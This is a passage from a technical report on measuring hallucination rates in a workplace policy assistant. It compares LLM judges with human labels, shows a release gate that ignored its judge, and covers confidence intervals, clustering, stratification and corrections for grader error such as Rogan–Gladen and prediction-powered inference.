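The entailment model flagged nearly everything because the short reference answers implied almost nothing that a full sentence states. Vectara's model, which also gives a score between 0 and 1, raised no false alarms on the 408 responses but missed almost three-quarters of the hallucinated ones. On RAGTruth's relabelled test portion, it caught 61% of hallucinated responses. If the version behind Vectara's leaderboard makes similar mistakes, the hallucination rates published there are too low. However, the team that made the comparison was testing its own competing system, and a language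 model helped select the labels that the team revised.

The last two rows are for 2026 models instructed to flag only contradictions and false details. The human labels used the same standard, which two annotators applied consistently (kappa 0.81). Even so, GPT-5.4 missed about one hallucinated answer in eight, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed about one in seven. Newer models are probably better judges, but the employer would still have to measure how well they judge its own answers.

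Stronger judges seem to catch more unsupported claims. RT4CHART normally uses GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Replacing it with GLM-4.7 raised sensitivity on the 408 responses from 72% to 98% and lowered precision from 85% to 81%. On the relabelled test portion, sensitivity reached 99%, but a third of the flags were wrong.

*FaithBench* (2024) is a deliberately difficult test set of human-labeled summaries on which existing detectors disagreed. None of the twelve detectors tested did much better than guessing. GPT-4o and the best entailment-style model each scored 56% in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50%. The way the summaries were chosen partly explains these scores, since detectors that contradict each other cannot all be right.

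A later method, FaithJudge, did much better by adding human-labelled summaries of the same article to the judge's instructions. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84% using OpenAI's o3-mini. The improvement suggests that worked examples from the employer's own policies would help a judge. Balanced accuracy does not show whether the remaining errors are misses or false alarms.

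In TRIVIA+, every detector also did worse on source texts over 5,000 characters, a length that many staff policies exceed. The judge's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and precision, fell from 0.72 for medium-length texts to 0.62 for long ones, and the trained Mistral model's fell from 0.70 to 0.50. Giving the judge only a few relevant paragraphs would make its task easier, but it would then mark a claim as unsupported if the paragraph supporting it was left out.

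Testing a grader on planted errors overstates how well it detects natural ones. The trained detector caught 99% of the hallucinations in HaluEval, where a language model wrote wrong answers on request, but only 77% of the naturally occurring ones in TRIVIA+. An evaluator who tests a judge by inserting mistakes into good answers will probably overestimate its sensitivity too.

The largest comparison of human and automated support labels comes from TREC, an evaluation programme run by the US standards agency NIST. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 45 systems to 36 questions taken from Bing searches. For each answer sentence, a human assessor and GPT-4o each read the first passage the sentence cited and labelled the support as full, partial or none. Their labels matched for 56% of 6,742 sentences. Kappa, calculated from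 the published label counts, is about 0.33.

GPT-4o was more lenient than the human assessors, choosing "no support" for 18% of the sentences, compared with their 35%. But it isn't clear that the human assessors were right, because an independent assessor who later relabelled 537 randomly sampled pairs agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with them (0.07). Both values are very low, so none of these labels is a safe basis for claims about rare errors.

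Despite this, GPT-4o and the people ranked the 45 systems in a similar order. Individual mistakes partly cancel out when hundreds of labels go into each system's score, and a judge that is too lenient with every system can still put them in the right order. The employer could therefore trust an automated judge more to compare two versions of its assistant than to estimate a hallucination rate.

Finding the right evidence is also hard to automate. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports a separate test in which systems judged whether passages were relevant to a question. The best systems matched the human labels only 30% to 34% of the time. Relevance differs from support, but a grader has to find relevant passages before it can decide whether they support a claim.

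For another 14 questions, the TREC assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The different questions may account for part of the rise, but GPT-4o's labels probably influenced the assessors too. Human graders should therefore finish labeling before they see the judge's labels.

For the policy assistant, it makes sense to have people label all 500 answers, then run the judge and have the adjudicator review every disagreement. Suppose 10 of the 500 answers are hallucinated and the judge performs as GPT-5.4 did on the general-knowledge answers. It would flag about nine of the 10 hallucinated answers and 75 of the 490 good ones. Reviewing the 75 false alarms would take a day and may reveal errors that both labelers missed. The judge alone would have flagged nearly 17% of the answers when the true rate was 2%, so an evaluator cannot report the judge's rate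 without correcting it statistically.

### A release gate that was not connected to its judge

A good judge helps only if someone acts on its labels. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food and drink ordering agent built by their company, Lumivate. The agent searched a menu, filled a cart and placed the order after the customer confirmed. A program generated test conversations in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand, and an automated judge scored each one. A release gate, which decides whether a version of the agent can go live, then passed or failed each conversation.

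The gate passed every conversation in one batch of 100, but a person who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. In another batch, human review found nine recurring problems and the automated checks caught two of them, roughly the "one in five" of the title. Many of the problems across the study involved several turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered. In one test, a customer asked about the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that scores only the tone of the last reply cannot detect whether the agent checked the cart for dairy.

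Besides detecting errors poorly, the judge had no suitable category for many of the problems it did report. In a separate set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. By a keyword count, 114 of these notes described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order. The judge could give scores only for understanding the customer's intent, matching the brand's voice and personalising the reply, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice.

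The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule in the test program. All 220 conversations passed. A better category would not have changed that, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. In an earlier set of 381, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the system discarded its bug notes. This is plausible, but they did not measure how many of the notes were correct. The judge wrote notes for 57% of the 220 conversations. When two people labelled 80 of the test conversations without seeing the judge's output, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). Unless they missed a lot of defects, many of the notes were false alarms. Connecting the notes directly to the gate could therefore have blocked many good conversations.

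The human labels were imperfect too. The two people agreed on 90% of the 80 conversations, with a kappa of 0.61. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect. A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects in the main batch, so the batch may have contained more.

The study covers one agent from one company, and its test program deliberately generated many difficult conversations. Most of the defects were ordering mistakes rather than unsupported claims about a document. For these reasons, the employer cannot use the study to estimate what share of hallucinations a judge would miss. The study does show that a gate can report zero failures while people find many defects in the same conversations, and that ordinary software design can be the cause.

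The employer can check for the same fault before relying on its own gate. The evaluator takes 20 answers that people have confirmed as hallucinated, including some with invented deadlines and some that use the 2023 policy, and runs them through the judge, the scoring form and the gate. For each answer, the evaluator records whether the judge found the unsupported claim, whether the form had a category for it and whether the gate failed the answer. If the judge finds 17 and the gate fails none, a better judge will not help until the gate uses the judge's findings.

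## Putting a confidence interval on the rate

We assume for now that every label is right. The evaluator has drawn 600 questions at random from the year's log, and 9 of the answers (1.5%) are hallucinated. At a million questions a year, the estimate is 15,000 hallucinated answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8,000 to 28,000.

### From a count to an estimate

Let *p* be the unknown hallucination rate over the whole year. Each question drawn at random has probability *p* of getting a hallucinated answer. If the draws are independent, the number of hallucinated answers *x* among *n* questions follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin:

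P(*x*) = [*n*! / (*x*! (*n* − *x*)!)] × *p*ˣ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The average count is *np*, so the estimate *x*/*n* equals *p* on average. It is also the value of *p* that makes the observed count most likely. The typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, called the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate of 1.5% and 600 questions, it is about 0.5 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many questions. The number of questions staff ask in total hardly affects the error, so a sample of 600 would be almost as uncertain if they asked only 10,000 a year.

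### Why the usual interval fails

Most introductory textbooks calculate the interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.5% to 2.5%. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this interval for language-model tests with many questions.

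Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the normal interval for tests with thousands of questions but not for those with fewer than a few hundred. They simulated tests whose true scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, then counted how often each type of interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time.

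Low rates make the problem worse, even in larger samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. The normal interval contains the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 questions, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. Coverage drops because a single failure in 591 gives an upper limit just above 0.5%, while a single failure in 592 gives one just below. A test of this size produces exactly one failure about 15% of the time, and with 592 questions all of those intervals miss the true rate.

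The formula goes wrong because it calculates the standard error from the estimate itself. A sample that happens to contain few failures therefore gets both a low estimate and a narrow interval. The interval is also symmetric, although the binomial distribution is lopsided at low rates, and with one to three failures its lower limit is below zero. The formula's accuracy depends more on the number of failures than on the number of questions, so a sample of 600 questions with 9 failures is still small for this purpose.

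### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the estimate. It contains every *p* that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of *x*/*n*. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two limits, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[*x* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²)

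For 9 in 600, this is (10.92 ± 6.14) / 603.84, or 0.8% to 2.8%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which 9 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 9 or fewer would. A true rate of 1% stays inside, because it would produce 9 or more failures in about 15% of samples. A true rate of 3% is outside, because it would produce 9 or fewer in under 2%. In general, the limits solve

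P(*X* ≥ *x* | *p*_lower) = 0.025 and P(*X* ≤ *x* | *p*_upper) = 0.025

They have no simple formula, but SciPy, a free Python library, computes both this interval and Wilson's.

| 95% interval | 9 failures in 600 | 3 failures in 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5% to 2.5% | −0.1% to 1.1% |
| Wilson | 0.8% to 2.8% | 0.2% to 1.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.7% to 2.8% | 0.1% to 1.5% |

Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless somebody needs the guarantee. Wilson's coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below it. Coverage is worst when the true rate is very near zero. With 600 questions, it drops to roughly 84% at a true rate of about 0.03%, because any failure in the sample puts the lower limit above the true rate.

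The Wilson interval is therefore the better default for reporting a measured rate, and Clopper–Pearson is better when a contract or release decision depends on the stated confidence. For the policy assistant, the choice hardly matters because the two upper limits agree to one decimal place. Both methods also work when a test finds no failures, whereas the normal interval then has zero width.

### Questions that share a document

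The binomial formula assumes that errors are independent. They aren't if the evaluator picks 50 policies at random and writes 12 questions about each. If the search keeps returning the 2023 leave policy, several of the 12 questions on leave will get wrong answers for the same reason.

The within-document correlation ρ measures this tendency on a scale where 0 means failures are unrelated and 1 means all questions on a document succeed or fail together. At an overall failure rate of 1.5%, even a ρ of 0.1 means that once one question on a document has failed, another question on it has about an 11% chance of failing.

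The effect on the variance follows from counting pairs. If answers were independent, the number of failures among *m* questions on one document would have variance *mp*(1 − *p*). Each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of questions adds ρ*p*(1 − *p*) to this. Dividing the total by the independent value gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 12 questions per document and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.1. The 600 questions are then worth about 600 / 2.1 = 286 independent ones. Putting 286 questions and the same 1.5% into Wilson's formula gives an interval of 0.6% to 3.7%. The loss depends heavily on how the evaluator spreads the questions:

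| Documents × questions each | Design effect | Effective sample | Wilson interval at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 2 | 1.1 | 545 | 0.8% to 2.9% |
| 50 × 12 | 2.1 | 286 | 0.6% to 3.7% |
| 20 × 30 | 3.9 | 154 | 0.4% to 4.9% |

Published tests show that the loss can be large. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem had its own template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test about industrial maintenance, each rule produced about 45 questions, with a correlation of about 0.9 among them. The whole benchmark was equivalent to only about 130 independent questions, and accounting for the correlation raised the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5.

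The right value of ρ for the policy assistant is unknown. Qiu predicted the increase in variation quite well from a pilot on other questions, but a pilot of 200 questions at a 1.5% failure rate would contain about three failures, too few to estimate a correlation. The evaluator can instead calculate the interval for several values of ρ. At 0.3, the upper limit in the 50-document design rises to 5.2%. If documents have different numbers of questions, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using the average number for *m*. That works less well when a few documents supply most of the questions, because those questions belong to groups larger than the average.

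Miller describes another method, which calculates a clustered standard error directly from the labels by adding together the scores' deviations from the average within each group. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, but on RACE-H, a similar test, it was only 10% larger.

Both methods are approximations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula a heuristic, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each group have its own failure rate. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a model of this kind was the only method with the right coverage across sample sizes, while clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. The 3.7% is reasonable for planning, but a statistician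 should fit the beta-binomial model before anyone relies on it.

A random sample of logged questions needs no such correction for the year it covers, even if a quarter of the questions concern leave, because each question is drawn independently and policies appear in proportion to how often people ask about them. The correction matters again if the employer wants to apply the rate to policies it has not written yet, because the current documents are then a sample too.

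### Running the same question many times

The assistant may answer the same question differently on different days, so an evaluator might run each of the 600 questions ten times. If 90 of the 6,000 answers are hallucinated, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 1.2% to 1.8%. This is probably too narrow, because the formula treats repeated answers to the same question as independent.

That interval is wrong as a statement about other questions. Repeated runs show how consistently the assistant handles "How many days of leave carry over?" They provide no information about mileage or redundancy pay. Miller separates the two sources of variation. With *K* runs of each of *n* questions, the variance of the estimated rate is

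(variance between questions + average variance within a question / *K*) / *n*

More runs reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two terms by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. In about 80% of the model-problem pairs, the model either passed all five runs or failed all five. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Treating all the runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for generalizing to new problems.

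The design effect applies here with the question as the group. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeated answers to one question are never worth more than 1/ρ independent questions, however many times the evaluator repeats it. In that study, models graded the same items ten times, and on one benchmark the ten grades were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent grades. If ρ were about 0.74, the median that Zhou and colleagues found, the 6,000 answers would be worth about 780 independent questions. The interval would be 0.9% to 2.6%, only slightly narrower than the 0.8% to 2.8% from running each question once.

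Hallucinations may be less consistent than programming errors. An outdated policy in the folder probably causes the same mistake every time, while an invented deadline may appear in one run out of five. If most failures are intermittent, repeats are more useful. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough to estimate the two terms, so the evaluator can repeat part of the test before deciding. Setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness is a bad idea unless the live assistant also runs that way, because the test would measure a different system.

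### Combining the strata

The held-back test of 500 questions has a different mix from the log, so the evaluator calculates a rate for each stratum, multiplies it by the stratum's share of traffic and adds the results. Suppose the test found 12 hallucinated answers:

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Hallucinated | Rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 55% | 1 of 150 | 0.7% | 0.37% |
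| Rule with an exception | 18% | 1 of 90 | 1.1% | 0.20% |
| Several documents | 9% | 2 of 70 | 2.9% | 0.26% |
| Superseded version | 7% | 3 of 70 | 4.3% | 0.30% |
| False premise | 3% | 3 of 50 | 6.0% | 0.18% |
| Unanswerable | 8% | 2 of 70 | 2.9% | 0.23% |
| Total | 100% | 12 of 500 | 2.4% unweighted | 1.5% |

The weighted rate is 1.5%, compared with 2.4% without the weights. The variance of the weighted rate is the sum over strata of *W*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *W* is the stratum's share of traffic, *p* its rate and *n* its number of test questions. This gives a standard error of 0.52 percentage points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 560 questions. Wilson's formula with 560 questions gives a rough interval of 0.8% to 2.9%. The traffic shares are estimated from 2,500 logged questions, which adds almost no uncertainty.

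About half of the variance comes from the single-fact stratum, although it has the lowest rate. Each of its 150 test questions stands for about 3,700 real ones, whereas each false-premise question stands for 600. One more failure among the single-fact questions would raise the overall rate from 1.5% to 1.9%, so the graders should check those answers especially carefully. The rates for individual strata are much less certain than the overall rate. For example, 3 failures in 50 false-premise questions give an interval of 2% to 16%.

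Grouping questions can also reduce the number a test needs. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly picks the next question from whichever group contributes most to the uncertainty. On three public benchmarks, it produced about equally accurate estimates with 60–80% of the questions. Its intervals remain valid under repeated checking. If an evaluator instead recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every batch and stops when the result looks good, the interval will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time.

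### Telling 1% from 2%

Suppose a supplier offers a new version of the assistant that it expects to halve the hallucination rate from 2% to 1%. That would spare staff 10,000 hallucinated answers a year, but it takes a surprisingly large test to confirm. Evaluators usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. If each version answers its own random sample, the number of questions per version is

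*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing rates of 1% and 2% requires about 2,320 questions per version (7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001). With 600 questions per version, the worse version's rate would have to be about 3.4% for the test to have the same chance of distinguishing it from 1%.

Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number needed, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. Miller's formula for this case replaces the bracketed term with the variance of the difference in scores on a single question. The test needs about 1,560 questions if the old version also fails half of the questions that the new version fails, and about 780 if it fails all of them. At six minutes an answer, grading both versions on 1,560 questions would take each human grader 312 hours.

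When failures are few, counting the questions on which two versions differ is safer than using the normal approximation. Suppose that on the same 600 questions the old version fails 15 and the new one fails 9, and that 6 of these failures are shared. Of the 12 questions on which they differ, the old version failed 9 and the new one 3. If the versions were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that failed each of these 12 questions, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. The new version may well be better, but this test does not establish that it is.

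Many published comparisons are no more conclusive. Khoeurn and colleagues compared their multi-step system with simple RAG on the same questions over three runs. On a two-point scale for correctness, the multi-step system scored 0.06 points higher in one grading, with an interval from −0.08 to +0.20, and 0.01 lower in a second. Its advantage in completeness was clear, at 0.23 points with an interval from 0.12 to 0.34. Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models, and 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were too close to separate.

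### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 0.8% to 2.8% accounts for randomness in both the selection of questions and the assistant's answers, since each question received one randomly generated answer. Evaluations often understate even these sources of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. Correct intervals would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

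The confidence interval doesn't account for wrong labels, and correcting for them requires separate data on the grader's mistakes. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had several small models label the same answers from medical chatbots. One judge's labels showed that the chatbots advised seeing a doctor more often when patients wrote with few details, another's showed the opposite, and both differences were statistically significant. The judges' average kappa was only 0.118. More answers would have narrowed both intervals without showing which judge was right.

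An unrepresentative question set causes the same kind of error. Generating 60,000 questions from the policies would shrink the interval to a fraction of a percentage point without making the questions any more like the ones staff ask.

The interval also applies only to the assistant as it was on the day of the test. If the supplier replaces the language model, or HR uploads a revised travel policy and leaves the old one in the folder, the true rate can move outside 0.8% to 2.8%. The evaluator should therefore report the test date, model version and corpus version with the interval, and repeat the test after any substantial change.

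## Correcting the rate for mistakes by the grader

People can label 500 answers carefully, but a larger sample usually goes to an automated judge. Suppose the judge checks 2,000 of the policy assistant's answers, drawn at random from the log, and flags 30 as hallucinated, or 1.5%. Some of the 30 are probably false alarms, and some of the other 1,970 are probably hallucinated, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 1.5%. If the evaluator knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can work out the true rate with a little algebra.

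### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise some false alarms. Let *h* be the true hallucination rate. The judge flags a hallucinated answer with a probability equal to its sensitivity, and a good answer with a probability of 1 − specificity. Therefore

flagged rate = sensitivity × *h* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *h*)

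and solving for *h* gives

*h* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.995, the corrected rate is 0.010 / 0.745, or about 1.3%, which means about 27 of the 2,000 answers are hallucinated. The judge flagged 20 of them and missed 7, and its other 10 flags were false alarms. The raw rate of 1.5% is close to the corrected rate only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel. This judge's raw rate is too high when the true rate is below about 2% and too low when it is above.

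*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to the share of correct answers. Its "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, which this report calls specificity, and its "specificity" is this report's sensitivity. An evaluator who uses the paper's formula or software for hallucinations has to swap the two. Without the swap, this example gives an impossible hallucination rate of −32%, but the mistake could go unnoticed if the judge's sensitivity and specificity were closer together.

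### Why specificity matters most

The corrected rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity, which is hard to measure precisely. In the table, only the specificity varies, while the 30 flags and the sensitivity of 0.75 stay fixed.

| Specificity | False alarms expected in 2,000 good answers | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 0.998 | 4 | 1.7% |
| 0.995 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 0.990 | 20 | 0.7% |
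| 0.985 | 30 | 0.0% |
| 0.980 | 40 | −0.7% |

A judge with a specificity of 0.98 should flag about 40 answers even if none is hallucinated, but this one flagged only 30. That could happen by chance, with a probability of about 6%, but more likely 0.98 is the wrong specificity for these answers. Software that replaces the resulting negative estimate with zero hides the problem, because a reader may think the benchmark found no hallucinations.

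Sensitivity affects the estimate much less than specificity does. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.90 lowers the estimate only from 1.3% to 1.1%. Near a true rate of 1.3%, an error of one percentage point in the specificity moves the estimate by about 1.3 points, while the same error in the sensitivity moves it by about 0.02 points. This is because the judge can wrongly flag any of 1,973 good answers but can miss at most 27 hallucinated ones.

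*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of posts to estimate how often users see forbidden content. If 0.1% of views are violations, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. Pinterest therefore adjusts the model's instructions to minimise false alarms while keeping sensitivity acceptable. As a rule of thumb, it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. In the policy example, the false-alarm rate is a third of the measured rate, which is above that threshold.

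A specificity of 0.98 is optimistic for many judges. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini's labels with human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The judge missed 0.5% of the incorrect answers but rejected 8.5% of the correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 170 of 2,000 correct answers. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had even lower specificities in tests by Valjakka and colleagues.

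The correction can also fail because of a single label. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often language models recommend products, films or businesses that are not in a catalogue. After correction, three of the four rates for films were negative, which Ravikumar attributes to having only three human-labelled films outside the catalogue. According to the published error counts, however, the judge had also wrongly rejected one of about 40 films in the catalogue. That mistake implies a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, which is higher than three of the four measured rates.

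### Adding the uncertainty of the calibration set

The evaluator estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is itself a sample. Suppose the judge flags 2 of the 400 good answers in this set and 45 of the 60 hallucinated ones. These counts give the specificity of 0.995 and sensitivity of 0.75 used above, but another 400 good answers might easily have produced no false alarms or five.

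Lee and colleagues' interval combines the uncertainty in the flagged rate *f*, the specificity *Sp* and the sensitivity *Se*. With hallucination as the event, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *h*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*_good + *h*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*_hall] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

where *n* is the number of answers that only the judge labelled, and *m*_good and *m*_hall are the numbers of good and hallucinated calibration answers. Before using the formula, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration group, and about two of each to the judged answers. This prevents a small calibration set with no false alarms from counting as proof of perfect specificity. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly.

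For the policy assistant, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 2.5%. If the evaluator knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the interval would be about 0.7% to 2.2%. Nearly 70% of the variance comes from having only 400 good calibration answers, and less than 2% comes from having only 60 hallucinated ones.

This suggests putting most of the labelling effort into good answers. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of calibration labels, which in the terms used here is

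*m*_hall / *m*_good ≈ [*f* / (1 − *f*)] × √[(1 − *Se*) / (1 − *Sp*)]

For this judge, the rule gives about 11 hallucinated answers for every 100 good ones. They suggest estimating the judge's error rates from a pilot with perhaps ten answers of each kind. That is too few here, because a judge with a specificity of 0.995 would usually make no mistakes on ten good answers.

Even a modest number of hallucinated answers is hard to collect. At a true rate of 1.3%, people would have to label about 4,500 random answers to find 60. The evaluator can't take them from the answers the judge flagged, because the judge would have caught every one and its sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Planted errors also make the sensitivity look too high.

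With this much labelling, it may be better to measure the rate directly from the human labels, without the judge. Lee and colleagues compare this with using the same number of human labels to calibrate the judge. They give a formula for when calibration is more precise. For a judge that has equal sensitivity and specificity and can label unlimited answers, both values must exceed about 98% when the true rate is 2%, or 99% when it is 1%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of seven judges was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. Vote shares there are often near 50%, where the required accuracy is lowest. On AlpacaEval, another set of paired answers, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

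In the policy example, raising the number of good calibration answers from 400 to 4,000 would narrow the interval to about 0.7% to 2.3%. People could instead label all 2,000 test answers in half the time. If they found 27 hallucinated answers, the interval would be 0.9% to 2.0%.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. To check whether the true rate is below 2%, the evaluator calculates the flagged rate expected at exactly 2%, which is 1.99% for this judge, and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. With the calibration set above and a 5% risk of wrongly passing the assistant, the assistant passes with up to 24 flags in 2,000. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the limit would be 29. The assistant in the example has 30 flags, so it fails either way.

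### Prediction-powered inference and maximum likelihood

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how far the judge's overall rate is off, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the judge flags 1.5% of a batch of 10,000 answers. People label 500 random answers from the batch and find 10 hallucinated ones (2.0%), while the judge flags 8 of the same 500 (1.6%). The judge's rate is 0.4 points too low on these answers, so PPI adds 0.4 points to the rate for the whole batch and gets 1.9%.

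A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = 2.0% + λ × (1.5% − 1.6%)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 gives the rate from the human labels alone. The method uses the λ expected to give the smallest variance, so a poor judge has little influence on the result.

Maximum likelihood uses the same data to find the hallucination rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed human and judge labels most probable. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels, this method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. Ordinary PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is less precise still.

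Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using human labels for a random tenth of each set. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Those from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost useless. The judges were weak and there were only 40 to 50 human labels, so the gap would be smaller with better judges and more labels. Their simulations covered true rates from 10% to 90%, so they do not show how well the intervals work when the true rate is 1%.

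PPI++ and maximum likelihood are more precise than Rogan–Gladen, but they require a stronger assumption, that the human-labelled answers are a random sample of the answers being measured. If the evaluator adds extra hallucinated answers to the calibration set, both methods will overestimate the rate unless the calculation allows for the additions. Rogan–Gladen still works as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the calibration set as in the answers being measured.

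The benefit of adding a judge depends on the squared correlation ρ² between its labels and the human ones:

ρ² = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)² *h*(1 − *h*) / [*f*(1 − *f*)]

With unlimited judged answers, PPI++ reduces the variance of the human-only estimate by the fraction ρ². For the judge with a specificity of 0.995, ρ² is about 0.5, so 500 human labels with PPI++ give an estimate as precise as about 1,000 human labels alone. For a judge with the error rates that Valjakka and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4, ρ² is 0.08 at a true rate of 2%, and the 500 labels are equivalent to about 540.

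Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies PPI automatically and requires at least 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low when hallucinations are rare. If 2% of answers are hallucinated, a random sample of 15 will include no hallucinations about 74% of the time. Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on raw judge labels, however well the judge agrees with people. For many measures of agreement between numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

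With few human labels, maximum likelihood can give implausible estimates of the judge's error rates, such as a sensitivity far below anything the labels suggest. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts sensitivity and specificity to ranges calculated from the human labels, which adds a small bias but reduces random variation. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, about the same improvement as adding roughly 10% more human labels. Applying the method separately to answers grouped by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%.

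The improvements were largest when labels were scarce, which suits the policy assistant. But Shen and colleagues also show that when failures are rare, a wrong limit on the false-alarm rate causes most of the bias, so the limits have to be based on enough good answers to estimate that rate precisely.

### When the calibration comes from another system

A judge can make more mistakes on one assistant's answers than on another's, for example because they are longer or more hedged. A calibration may therefore be wrong for a different assistant, even though Rogan–Gladen appears to allow reusing it because sensitivity and specificity describe the judge and not the assistant. This matters if a supplier offers a judge already calibrated on other customers' answers, or if the employer wants to keep last year's calibration after changing the language model.

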